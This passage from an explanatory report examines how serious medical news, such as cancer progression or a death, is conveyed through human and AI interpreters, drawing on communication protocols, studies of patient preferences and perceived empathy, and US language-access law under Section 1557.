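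*Invitation* means asking how much the patient wants to know. Baile and colleagues cite a 1982 survey in which 96% of Americans wanted to be told if they had cancer, and 85% wanted a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if the outlook was grave. The doctor has to ask to find out which patients don't want this information. An indirect answer such as *Lo que usted diga, doctor* ("Whatever you say, doctor") could mean "tell me everything" or "you decide". The interpreter should keep the ambiguity so that the doctor asks again. If the daughter answers for her mother, the interpreter has to make clear who spoke.

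*Information Sharing by Caregiver Language in Pediatric Serious Illness Care Conferences* analysed 29 conferences about seriously ill children, 11 of them interpreted, and found that clinicians rarely asked parents what they wanted to know, whether or not the conference was interpreted. Many interpreters therefore never get to interpret that question. Clinicians also told interpreted families less, making 117 biomedical statements per conference compared with 176 in English.

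The doctor gives the news (*knowledge*) only after this. Baile and colleagues advise giving a warning first, then using plain words such as "spread" instead of "metastasized", giving the information in small pieces, and checking that the patient has followed. The interpreter has to keep the warning before the news and use equally plain words. Doctors often make this difficult. In *Quality of Serious Illness Communication with Hospitalized Limited English Proficient Patients*, Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2025) studied how staff at a US teaching hospital used the Serious Illness Conversation Guide, a script for discussing a patient's outlook and goals. They observed or interviewed 14 interpreters and 18 clinicians. The interpreters thought patients often failed to understand because clinicians used abstract phrases or euphemisms that translated badly, such as "slippery slope", "I'm afraid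 that …" and "shifting toward therapies that are palliative in nature". "Critical abilities", a phrase from the guide itself, confused some patients even in English.

NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, which accompanies its draft standards, uses a similar case to illustrate when an interpreter should ask for clarification. In a family meeting about a dying patient, a clinician says "comfort measures only" without explaining it. The phrase means giving up treatment that aims to prolong life, but a word-for-word translation could sound like an offer of small comforts, such as extra pillows.

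In the fifth step, *empathy*, the doctor notices the patient's emotion, works out what it is and what caused it, and shows an understanding of why the patient feels that way. In Baile and colleagues' example, a patient starts to cry on hearing that her tumour has grown. The doctor moves closer, offers a tissue, waits, and says, "I wish the news were better." In their survey at a 1998 cancer conference, 52% of respondents expected this to be the hardest step.

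A doctor can see tears without an interpreter, but needs one to recognize signs of distress in what people say. *A Talking Map for Family Meetings in the Intensive Care Unit* lists asking the same question several times, and asking questions with no factual answer, such as "Why did God let this happen?" The interpreter has to convey a repeated question as fully the third time as the first. A human interpreter, unlike an app, might be tempted to shorten it to "she's asking about the treatment again".

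In the last step, *strategy and summary*, the doctor discusses what happens next, once the patient is ready, and checks what she has understood. This check can expose mistranslations as well as misunderstandings. If an app has translated "We can't cure this cancer" as "We can", and the patient then says that the doctors can cure her, an accurate translation of her words will reveal the mistake. The check works only if the doctor asks her to summarize in her own words, because she would sincerely answer yes to "Do you understand?"

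### "I'm afraid the treatment is no longer helping"

Suppose the doctor says this sentence to the mother. Here are three ways it could come out in Spanish.

| | Spanish | What she hears |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | *Tengo miedo de que el tratamiento ya no esté ayudando* | I'm frightened that the treatment may no longer be helping |
| Misleading | *Me temo que el tratamiento todavía no está ayudando* | I'm afraid the treatment isn't helping yet |
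| Good | *Lamento decirle que el tratamiento ya no le está ayudando* | I'm sorry to tell you that the treatment is no longer helping you |

The literal version makes the doctor sound scared and turns a fact into a possibility. The misleading version is more dangerous because it is fluent and polite. It replaces *ya no* ("no longer") with *todavía no* ("not yet"), so she hears that she should keep waiting. Baile and colleagues point out that patients tend to overestimate how well treatment works, so she may well believe it.

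Spanish has an idiom for "I'm afraid", *me temo que*, and a current language model would very probably use it correctly. The risk of error should be greater in languages that lack such an idiom and have less text for a model to learn from.

After this sentence the doctor should stop talking. LingualAI's delay averages 9.7 seconds, so if the doctor waits ten seconds and then moves on, the mother has only just heard the news and has had almost no silence. The doctor has to time the pause from the end of the translation, as with a human interpreter who waits for the speaker to finish.

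Then the mother asks, *¿Ya no hay nada que hacer?*, "Is there nothing more to be done?" Without the rising intonation, the same Spanish words are a statement, "There's nothing more to be done." If the app misses the intonation, it will sound to the doctor as if she has accepted that she is dying. The doctor might then offer sympathy and leave her question unanswered. Under SPIKES, the doctor would answer it by talking about what the team can still do, such as controlling her pain.

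### When the news is a death

Training for telling a family about a death follows a similar order, but puts more emphasis on using the word "dead" or "died." In GRIEV_ING, a protocol taught to emergency doctors, the doctor says one of these words, avoids euphemisms, and then stays silent to give the family space. The underscore in the name stands for that space.

Euphemisms for death are risky in English and can be worse in translation. "He passed this morning" could become *Pasó esta mañana*, which means "He came by this morning" or "It happened this morning". "He's gone" could become *Se ha ido*, "He has left". A good interpreter who understands "passed" says *falleció*, which is more formal than *murió* ("he died") but just as clear. An interpreter who isn't sure has to ask the doctor in front of the family, so it is much better for them to agree on the word beforehand. The interpreter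 also shouldn't add a consolation the doctor didn't offer, such as saying that the dead man is now at peace.

An interpreter may sometimes be the wrong person to deliver the news. *Inuit interpreters engaged in end-of-life care in Nunavik, Northern Quebec* reports that health teams often expect interpreters to pass on news of deaths and terminal diagnoses. In Nunavik, that task traditionally belongs to community leaders and elders, whose experience equips them to respond to a family's grief. Several interpreters felt overwhelmed. An interpreting app would spare them this task, but it would also lack an elder's experience and place in the community.

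Passing on news of a diagnosis or death can be hard on interpreters, though the evidence is mixed. *The emotional effects on professional interpreters of interpreting palliative care conversations*, a review, cites an American survey in which 76% of respondents found conversations about the end of life more stressful than others. But in an Australian survey, about 84% scored low for secondary traumatic stress and the rest scored moderate.

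Interpreters are strained partly by having to say things they would never have chosen to say. One interpreter told Holdsworth and colleagues about a doctor who told a woman that she was dying and needed to accept it so that she would stop coming back. The interpreter repeated all of it. The woman looked at the interpreter, not the doctor, and said, "So I'm dying." Another interpreter explained that the code of ethics leaves little room to compensate for a doctor who handles the conversation badly. A few interpreters compensate anyway. *Spanish medical interpreters' management of challenges in end of life discussions*, based on interviews with 17 interpreters, found that deliberate changes were rare and came when a clinician seemed to lack empathy. An app would probably also have translated everything the doctor told the woman, which would have been accurate but no kinder to her.

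### Whether support helps families

The best evidence that these elements matter comes from intensive care. *Family meetings in palliative care* (Hudson, Quinn and colleagues, 2008) describes an analysis of 51 family conferences in four American intensive care units and a survey of 169 relatives. Relatives were more satisfied when clinicians more often assured them that the patient would not be abandoned before death, would be comfortable and would not suffer, and when clinicians more often supported the family's decisions about care, including whether to withdraw life support.

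The study was observational, so part of the effect may come from other things that warmer doctors also did well. In 29% of the conferences, or about 15, clinicians missed an opportunity to listen and respond, to acknowledge an emotion, or to explain a principle of care, for instance by asking what the patient would have wanted. These appear to be the same 51 English-speaking conferences that Thornton and colleagues later compared with interpreted ones. Clinicians offered even less support in the interpreted conferences, so the interpreters had less of it to convey.

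A French trial provides stronger evidence because it assigned families at random. *A communication strategy and brochure for relatives of patients dying* (2007) involved relatives of 126 patients dying in 22 intensive care units. Half the families had the usual conference, while the others had a conference with a planned format and received a brochure on bereavement. The planned conferences lasted a median of 30 minutes, compared with 20 for the usual ones, and relatives spoke for 14 minutes rather than five.

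| Relatives 90 days after the death | Planned conference and brochure | Usual conference |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of post-traumatic stress | 45% | 69% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 45% | 67% |
| Symptoms of depression | 29% | 56% |

These differences are large for an intervention that added ten minutes and a brochure. The trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the brochure and how much from the conversation, and the researchers reached only 108 relatives after 90 days. Still, it suggests that a conference should give relatives time to talk. Relatives in the planned conferences spoke for nearly twice as long as the families in Thornton's interpreted ones. A human interpreter trained to interpret while the doctor is still talking could recover some of that time, and direct speech models might too.

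### Briefing the interpreter

Interpreters can prepare for all this only if they know what is coming. Interpreters told Holdsworth and colleagues that a briefing is helpful before most appointments but essential before these. An interpreter needs to know what the patient has already heard, what the doctor wants to achieve and what tone to take. Palliative care teams usually briefed interpreters, but practice varied among other clinicians. Telephone and video interpreters usually had no chance to be briefed.

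In one survey, 70.4% of interpreters said they seldom or never met the clinicians before a meeting about the goals of care, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Jimenez-Torres, Agosta and colleagues (2026), who cite the figure in *Language barriers and patient safety in supportive care*, describe the source as a national survey of 1,660 interpreters. According to Davis (2026), in *Medical Interpreters' Experience with Patients Who Are Near End-of-Life*, the researchers sent the questionnaire to 1,660 interpreters who worked for two Indiana hospitals, and only 162 replied. The 70.4% therefore represents about 114 people, and interpreters with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The finding does agree with what Holdsworth's interpreters described.

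Yeow and colleagues, the Mayo Clinic team behind the simulation with the cancer patient, designed a guide called CHECK-IN to make briefings more useful. It prompts the clinician to explain the purpose of the meeting and the key medical facts, and the interpreter to raise cultural points the clinician should know. The team randomly gave the guide to 11 of their 20 clinicians. Ten of the 11 liked it, and all 11 thought it practical. But the clinicians with the guide did no better than the other nine on three communication scales, scored by the interpreter, the actors and faculty observers.

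The trial doesn't show that briefings are useless, because all 20 clinicians had one. It compared briefings with and without a guide, and the same experienced interpreter took part every time. With so few clinicians, it could also have missed a moderate benefit from the guide. One clinician had never thought of explaining a case to the interpreter before going in, and planned to start.

Software could be easier to brief than a telephone interpreter. Davis, a hospice doctor, calls interpreters from patients' living rooms and bedrooms and has no way to speak to them first. With an app based on a general language model, a doctor could type a one-paragraph briefing before going in and ask which phrases to avoid. OpenAI's dedicated translation model couldn't be briefed this way because it takes no instructions.

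### The doctor on the robot's screen

In March 2019, staff at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, sent a wheeled robot with a video screen into the intensive care room of Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease. A doctor on the screen told him he would probably not live to go home. Quintana was hard of hearing in one ear, and the robot couldn't reach the other side of the bed, so his granddaughter had to repeat the news to him. He died soon afterwards. His family were appalled by how he was told. The hospital replied that doctors had already spoken to him in person and that the video call was a follow-up.

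No AI was involved in this case, though people sometimes cite it as a warning about AI. A human doctor chose the words and spoke them live. There was no language barrier either, although the granddaughter still ended up doing an ad hoc interpreter's job. The case shows that a family can find such news cruel when it comes from a screen, and that a remote speaker can't walk round the bed. It can't show how a patient would react to a doctor sitting beside the bed while a machine translates.

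### What software could carry, and what needs someone in the room

Software seems able to handle most of the wording. In Spanish, at least, a current language model can probably keep the warning before the news, choose *ya no* over *todavía no* and stay polite. For the few sentences that must never go wrong, such as "Your father has died", translators could record versions in advance for the app to play. Software may even have an advantage. Baile and colleagues cite experiments in which people were reluctant to deliver bad news, especially to someone already upset, and interpreters presumably feel the same reluctance because they have to say the words themselves.

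Timing and tone are harder, but better engineering could improve both. An app has to wait through a long silence, recognise a question from its intonation and say "I wish the news were better" without sounding like a recorded announcement. Developers would need to test this with people who are crying or talking over each other.

Other tasks need somebody at the bedside but don't require a second language. A doctor or nurse can draw the curtain, move closer, or notice that the patient is wringing her hands. A human interpreter on a screen can't do much of this either. One interpreter told Holdsworth and colleagues that video interpreters often can't see what is happening in the room, and that clinicians don't think interpreters need to.

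The hardest task for software is noticing and pointing out that someone may not have understood. This requires knowledge of both languages, a view of the patient and the confidence to interrupt. Suppose the mother nods and says *sí, doctor* after every sentence, but her expression hasn't changed since the word "hospice". The doctor may think she understands, while an interpreter beside her may recognise the yes as politeness and suggest that the doctor ask what she has understood. Designers could build an app that raises the same doubt, but current translation models from OpenAI and Google only translate. A doctor using one of them would have to ask the mother to explain each piece of news in her own words, whether or not she seemed confused.

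## Do patients and families want a human, and does it change how they feel?

In interviews, patients tend to say they want a person to interpret serious news and would accept a machine for routine matters. But a patient could ask for a person and feel no more supported, or choose a machine and understand less. Researchers have mostly studied what people say they want and how supported they feel. They know much less about what patients understand, and almost nothing about how they fare in the months afterward.

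### What patients say they want

The most direct evidence comes from a *NEJM Catalyst* study summarised in Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026). Twenty-three Spanish-speaking surgical patients watched simulated postoperative consultations, interpreted by either a human on video or an AI, and then discussed both in interviews. They liked the AI for routine or urgent matters because it was quick, convenient and private, and let them talk more directly to the clinician. For emotional, complicated or high-stakes conversations they preferred the human, who seemed more empathetic and more alert to cultural nuance. One patient said, "If I'm scared or it's something delicate, I prefer a person" (Abramovitch, 2026, *AI Medical Interpreter Findings in the NEJM Catalyst Study*).

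The patients complained of technical delays with video interpreters and wondered whether the interpreters passed everything on faithfully. They also worried about how the AI would handle emotion, culture and dialect. The AI supports five varieties of Spanish (Mexican, Cuban, Dominican, Puerto Rican and US), so a patient from Colombia or El Salvador would have good reason to ask about dialect.

Above all, patients wanted to choose for themselves. *Study examines perceptions of AI and RVI language interpretation tools* (Paone, 2026) reports that the researchers asked patients what they thought of each option at different points in their care, rather than asking for a single favourite. This helps reveal people's reasons, but it also makes "it depends" a likely answer. A sample of 23 hand-picked patients also can't show how common a view is. Even if the researchers had picked them at random and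 all 23 had wanted a person for bad news, up to about 12% of similar patients might still have preferred AI.

The bigger limitation is that nobody in the study received bad news. The patients watched a post-surgery follow-up and predicted what they would want in a more frightening conversation. They also compared the AI with a person on a screen, not one sitting beside them.

The study's AI interpreter came from No Barrier, which Abramovitch co-founded, and its video interpreters came from Jeenie, which is now testing its own AI interpreter. Both companies therefore stand to gain from the study's conclusion that hospitals should offer humans and AI together. Pennic (2026), in *NEJM Catalyst Study Validates No Barrier's Hybrid AI-Human Model*, calls the study independent. The word "validates" in the title is too strong because, as Jeenie points out, the study measured patients' trust, not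 the interpreters' accuracy.

In mid-2024, Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians at an American children's hospital and 20 caregivers, mostly parents, who spoke 11 languages between them (*Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, 2025). Both groups were open to AI where human services fell short, such as at night and at weekends, but they preferred people and wanted proof of accuracy first. "AI is cold," said a Mandarin-speaking caregiver, "but human is warm." A kidney specialist said that families remember intensive care conversations forever, and that it matters much more to have a human say the words.

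Most of these caregivers knew only Google Translate, so their views are weak evidence of how they would react to a current system. Fifteen of the 20 were also interviewed through a telephone interpreter, and they may have found it awkward to tell an interpreter that they would rather have a machine.

*Telehealth Care for People With Serious Illnesses* (Wang, Sudore and colleagues, 2025) reports on the patients closest to the scan case. It draws on interviews with 20 Cantonese- and Spanish-speaking patients and family caregivers from two palliative care clinics in San Francisco. In 15 cases the illness was cancer. They most wanted a doctor who spoke their language, and otherwise a certified interpreter. They felt more comfortable with the hospital's own interpreters, whom they met repeatedly, than with those from an outside company. One caregiver described chatting with the interpreter while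 they waited for the doctor. However, the clinics' video visits usually used outside interpreters assigned at random. Some families preferred to interpret themselves, partly because an interpreter could stretch a half-hour appointment to an hour.

Wang and colleagues did not ask about AI, but their findings complicate the choice between human and AI interpreters. An unfamiliar interpreter on a screen offers only part of what these patients valued in a human interpreter. They might lose less if an app replaced that interpreter than if it replaced someone they had known through months of treatment.

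Patients may also keep their preferences to themselves. Several people in the San Francisco study wondered whether they could see the doctor in person but never asked, because the clinic had already booked a video visit. "We're not going to say no," one caregiver said. The researchers did not find this among English-speaking patients in the same project. A hospital that makes an app the default and waits for objections will probably hear few.

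### Why some people prefer a machine

A "sensitive" conversation can mean hearing something frightening or having to say something embarrassing. People who would choose a machine for sensitive subjects are mostly thinking of embarrassment. One Spanish-speaking caregiver told Ficerai-Garland and colleagues that undressing would be easier with a device in the room than with an interpreter, even one who turned away. Another turned the video interpreter's screen away when discussing private matters. Even the caregiver who called AI cold thought some people might be more comfortable with nobody else there, if the translation was good enough.

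Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) offer an explanation in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*. In six studies with 3,341 participants, they found that people worried less about being judged when support came from an AI rather than a human, and that this improved their well-being. They argue that people expect a machine to have no feelings or social motives, and therefore no opinion of them to fear. The upsets they studied were minor, such as rude remarks, and they caution that the results may not apply to serious troubles or to meetings in person. Still, the mother in the scan case might find it easier to say through an app that she had stopped taking her tablets. The app would spare her only the interpreter's judgment, because the doctor would still hear what she said.

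Privacy matters more in a small language community, where the interpreter may be a neighbour or worship at the same church. Interpreters have a duty of confidentiality, but the patient has to trust them to keep it. One of the 23 surgical patients said, "With AI I feel like no one else is listening." That feeling may be mistaken, because some apps, such as Lexi's, keep transcripts. A patient who chooses an app for privacy should know who can read the transcripts.

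Other patients have had bad experiences with interpreters. For *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, Sevgi, Ong and colleagues (2026) held a discussion with seven Turkish speakers at a London eye hospital. The participants described interpreters who arrived late, were confrontational or abruptly ended calls, and several felt that interpreters talked down to them or left out clinical details. Their adult children were increasingly reluctant to help. One participant said, "Sometimes I don't want to tell the interpreter; I would rather speak in private."

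The group accepted Dora, an AI system, for routine calls after cataract surgery, with safeguards, but not for complex or emotional conversations. Dora speaks Turkish directly to the patient instead of interpreting for a doctor, so the call involves no third party. Some of the researchers work for Ufonia, which makes Dora.

The last reason is that people don't have to wait for an app. A Pashto-speaking caregiver whose daughter had severe tooth pain used Google Translate because no interpreter was available. This shows only that the caregiver preferred a machine to nothing. But an intensive care doctor told Ficerai-Garland and colleagues about a family who had an interpreter on the line and asked to turn the service off. The sound was poor and many of the answers made no sense, so the doctor switched to Google Translate.

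### Does the same reply feel better from a human?

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested whether people feel more supported when they believe a human wrote to them. In *AI can help people feel heard*, participants described a difficult situation and read a reply from either a human or Microsoft's Bing Chat. A label, which could be false, said whether the reply came from a human or AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. These effects roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people in this study felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate. The human writers were untrained (USC, 2024), so a skilled counsellor might have done better.

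Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of labeling a reply as human or AI. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had. In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read the reply. Those who thought it came from a human rated it as more empathic. The effect was modest (Cohen's *d* = 0.34). A randomly chosen person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time.

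Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a newer model and 272 participants, and found a slightly larger effect of 0.47. Average empathy ratings were high under both labels, at 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label. The label made less difference to whether people felt understood than to whether they felt the writer shared their emotions and cared about them.

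*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found weaker evidence that people rate advice lower when it is labelled as AI. Its 641 participants rated AI relationship advice as better than human advice (*d* = 0.41) whatever the label, and the label had no statistically significant effect. However, the study set a strict threshold for significance, and the averages leaned the same way as in Rubin's studies. The AI's advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for quality with a human label and 3.91 with an AI label. The participants were also judging advice meant for somebody else, and the source may matter more to a person who needs comfort.

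In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI would respond, and labeled both accurately. One of the situations participants imagined was arriving at their parents' house and finding that their father had died in his sleep. Across four studies, people chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI's responses as more empathetic.

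The AI led by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when students wrote the human responses, but by only about 0.2 when the researchers used highly rated human responses, some of them written by trained crisis responders. In the fourth study, 148 people described events from their own lives, and the AI led by about 0.26 points. But participants rated only responses from the source they had chosen for that event, so the difference may partly reflect which events they were willing to share with an AI. About a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time.

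### An interpreter conveys someone else's sympathy

These experiments are imperfect evidence about interpreting because the AI in them was the source of the sympathy. When a doctor says "I wish the news were better" through an app, the doctor chose the words and is sitting by the bed, where the patient can see the doctor's face. The patient may therefore give the doctor full credit for caring. If so, the penalty for an AI interpreter could be much smaller than the one Rubin and colleagues found.

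But some evidence suggests that a penalty would remain. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes an experiment in which about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated the human's advice as more empathic than the AI's (*d* = 0.27), and rated the jointly labelled advice no higher than the AI's. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that people felt less empathy from a "human" reply if they suspected that an AI had helped with it. In both studies, though, people thought the AI had helped write the message, and they may be less suspicious of an AI that translates a doctor's own words.

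The settings were very different too. Participants were mostly reading messages from strangers in a language they knew well. They did not have to wonder whether a translation was correct, or wait ten seconds to learn whether they were dying. The experiments also left out the in-person parts of an interpreter's work, such as small talk before the doctor arrives. Some of these differences could make the effect larger and others could make it smaller, so nobody can predict from a *d* of 0.34 how a patient would feel about an AI interpreter.

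### Understanding and later effects

The evidence on understanding is more limited. In the medical advice experiment, the label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand. This is only partly reassuring, because the words were the same under every label and participants only rated their own comprehension. None of these preference studies tested understanding by asking patients to explain the news in their own words.

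Feeling less supported could affect what patients do next. Festor and colleagues cite the medical advice research as showing that people were less willing to follow advice if they believed an AI had even partly produced it. But this finding is about stated willingness, and patients may act differently in practice.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited equally whether they believed they were talking to a human or an AI. Raveendhran and Foulk measured well-being only immediately after the support, so they can't say how long the benefit lasted.

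No published study appears to have followed patients or bereaved families for months after an AI interpreted grave news for them. Such follow-up is possible, since researchers in the French intensive care trial contacted relatives 90 days after the death.

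## What does the law require, and what does it leave open?

In the United States, a hospital that takes federal money must offer a qualified interpreter to any patient who needs one, even if it also has an interpreting app. This duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care on grounds including national origin. Federal regulators treat a failure to help people who speak little English as national origin discrimination. Nearly every hospital has to comply because Medicare payments count as federal money, according to a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024).

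### The federal rule

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current regulation in 2024. The relevant section, 45 CFR 92.201 (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*), requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to give each person with limited English proficiency "meaningful access" to care. Language help must be free, accurate and timely, and must protect the person's privacy and ability to make their own decisions. Companions have the same right, so a man whose wife has just died in intensive care should get an interpreter.

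For speech, the hospital must *offer* a qualified interpreter, and the patient may decline. For written text, it must *use* a qualified translator. If it uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

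The regulation also restricts the use of relatives as interpreters. A child may interpret only in an emergency that threatens someone's safety or welfare, until a qualified interpreter arrives and confirms what the child has conveyed. An adult relative may interpret in the same kind of emergency, or if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present and the relative out of the room. In the scan case, the hospital therefore can't rely on the daughter just because she is at the bedside. It needs a qualified interpreter present to find out whether her mother wants her to interpret.

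### A discharge sheet, a consent form and a diagnosis

A machine-translated discharge sheet will nearly always need review. It usually gives doses and reasons to come back, so accuracy is essential, and a phrase like "hold the kidney medicine" is also non-literal. A page about parking probably needs no review. Hospitals have to decide the cases in between for themselves. Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer whom Haynes interviewed, points out that the federal rules don't define "critical".

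Human review of a machine translation can be quick. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating each patient's discharge papers. According to Haynes, they now spend five to ten minutes correcting a machine's draft. A review this quick may still miss errors that matter.

A consent form meets all three conditions, since it affects the patient's rights, has to be accurate and contains technical language. But reviewing the form is not enough, because the patient also has to discuss the treatment with a doctor. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from HHS to health care organisations, states that the interpreter must make sure the patient fully understands the consequences of accepting or refusing treatment. Consent forms and discharge papers must also come with a notice, in English and at least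 15 other languages, that language help is free.

When a cancer diagnosis is spoken, a translator has no document to review. The hospital must offer a qualified interpreter. Regulators judging whether it has complied must give "substantial weight" to the importance of the communication, which should be high when a patient is told that a cancer has spread.

### Does the review requirement cover speech?

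Lawyers disagree about whether the machine translation clause applies to an app that translates speech. The clause mentions "the underlying text" and "source documents", and HHS described machine translation as "text based" in its letter. On a narrow reading, the clause covers letters and forms but not a conversation at the bedside.

Live AI speech would then fall under the duty to offer a qualified interpreter, and the app would have to meet the legal definition of one. That definition requires proficiency, impartiality and adherence to professional ethics. It also requires interpreting without changes, omissions or additions, while preserving the speaker's "tone, sentiment, and emotional level". LingualAI would struggle to preserve tone, since delivery was its weakest point. Human interpreters often fall short too, since those in Pham's intensive care conferences altered more than half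 of what they heard. But people, unlike software, can take on ethical duties and answer for breaking them. Haynes concludes that neither federal nor California rules currently recognise AI as a stand-alone substitute for a qualified interpreter.

In *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, a National Health Law Program guide, Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) read the clause more broadly. They take machine translation to include speech as well as text, so a qualified human would have to review the app's output whenever one of the three conditions applied. The regulation's definition partly supports this reading, because it mentions that text-based translation software sometimes accepts or produces audio. That description fits a cascade better than a direct speech-to-speech model, so two apps that sound the same to a patient could fall under different rules.

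The legal news site National Law Review takes a position between these two. It finds that the federal framework doesn't clearly include or exclude AI, but concludes that in practice AI can't replace a qualified human where meaningful access is at stake.

A vendor could argue that the law might let software interpret without human review, because the review clause specifies a "qualified human translator" while the interpreting clause requires only a "qualified interpreter". No Barrier already describes its AI interpreter as compliant with the Affordable Care Act. Oddly, though, this reading would require a human to check the letter confirming that the cancer had spread, but not the conversation in which the patient first heard about it.

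The vendor's better argument rests on the word "offer", since a patient who is genuinely offered an interpreter is free to choose the app instead. The offer has to be genuine, though, and some of the palliative care patients in San Francisco said they accepted whatever the clinic had arranged.

For the scan result, both the narrow and wide readings require the hospital to offer the mother a human interpreter. If she declines and chooses the app, only the wide reading requires a qualified person to check what the app told her. Haynes reports that HHS has ruled out AI as a substitute for a human interpreter in clinical, legal and consent-related settings, but the wording of both the regulation and the letter is less firm.

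### The December 2024 letter

The machine translation clause contains no exception for emergencies, but HHS described one in its letter of 5 December 2024. If a paramedic has to treat someone urgently and no other language help is available, it may be reasonable to use machine translation while somebody finds an interpreter. A qualified human translator must then check the translation "as soon as practicable".

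The paramedic in this example is presumably talking to the patient, so HHS seems to have applied the clause to speech, which favours the wide reading. Nobody can check a conversation afterwards without a record, so a hospital that wants to rely on the exception needs an app that keeps transcripts or recordings.

The exception suits urgent treatment better than urgent news. Suppose a man dies at two in the morning and the hospital can't find an interpreter who speaks his family's language. It is hard to call this a medical emergency, since nothing more can be done for him, but making his family wait until morning for the news would be cruel. The letter doesn't address this case. The hospital might argue that a short, machine-translated sentence met its general duty to take "reasonable steps" if an interpreter followed as soon as possible.

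HHS also wrote that when no human has to review a translated document, patients should be warned that it may contain errors. According to National Law Review, when the department wrote the regulation earlier that year, it considered requiring human review of every machine translation and requiring hospitals to tell patients when they used one, but decided against both.

The letter explains how HHS reads the law but doesn't bind hospitals. HHS's *Notice of Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents* has since announced the withdrawal of several documents, so hospitals should confirm that the letter still stands before relying on its emergency exception.

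### What has changed since 2025

Federal policy now does much less to help people with limited English, but the central duty on hospitals remains. In March 2025, President Trump signed an order that made English the country's official language and revoked a 2000 order telling federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The following month, the Justice Department withdrew its guidance for organisations that receive federal money (Federal Register, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security withdrew similar guidance in July 2026, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026).

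The Justice Department has also encouraged federal agencies to drop multilingual services they consider non-essential and to use AI for the translations they still need, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). This advice doesn't apply to hospitals; Youdelman and de Kervor explain that the order covers only federal agencies and doesn't change health care providers' duties under civil rights law.

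In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck out parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. According to the Federal Register notice (2026), the other provisions remain in force, and the machine translation clause was still in the published text in July 2026.

A change in how HHS enforces an older law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, may matter more. Title VI also bans national-origin discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. HHS used to enforce it against practices that had a discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended one. In July 2026, HHS limited enforcement to intentional discrimination, though it may use statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, notes that the change took effect immediately, without public consultation, and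 applies only to Title VI.

Hospitals rarely intend to discriminate when they fail to provide an interpreter. For example, a busy nurse might ask a patient's daughter to interpret because she is already there. Under Title VI alone, the patient would now have little recourse. The Section 1557 regulation gives her a stronger case because it sets out specific duties, which a hospital can breach unintentionally. A hospital might still argue that Section 1557 can't go further than Title VI, because it takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from that law.

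### Who enforces the rule, and who pays

HHS can investigate complaints and require a hospital to change its practices. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the department can, as a last resort, cut off federal money or refer the case to the Justice Department, and that patients can sue. These penalties could be serious, but no published enforcement case appears to have involved an AI interpreter. Recent cases have involved deaf patients. HHS (2026) resolved two complaints about communication with deaf patients in April 2026, and in September HHS (2026) reached an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over a deaf patient in its emergency department.

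Malpractice claims give hospitals another reason to use interpreters. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a study that found 35 malpractice and negligence cases between 2005 and 2009 in which language barriers played a significant part. Providers had not used competent interpreters in 32 of them. The cases cost just over $5 million, including legal fees, or about $140,000 each. For a large hospital, that risk is modest compared with the cost of daily interpreting.

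Hospitals generally have to pay for interpreting themselves. Medicare and most private insurers don't reimburse it, and only 18 states pay for it in the parts of Medicaid and the children's insurance programme where providers bill for each service. This makes a cheap app more attractive and the lack of a definition for "critical" more important.

Privacy law also limits which apps a hospital can use. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a technology company has to sign an agreement to protect identifiable health information before handling it for a hospital. Haynes reports that Google doesn't sign these agreements for the free Google Translate app, and that Apple doesn't sign them for its translation services. So doctors shouldn't use the Google Translate app to discuss a named patient's cancer, even though many have it on their phones and it's the app researchers have tested most often.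 Hospitals can instead build compliant tools with Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

### State laws

States have mostly chosen to require disclosure of AI use rather than ban it. California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed, but it doesn't require human review, according to National Law Review. Texas's AI act requires disclosure when AI is used in health care services or treatment. A disclaimer could help the mother decide whether to ask for a human interpreter, but it can't help her spot a mistake. It is unclear whether AB 3030 covers an app that only translates what a doctor has said.

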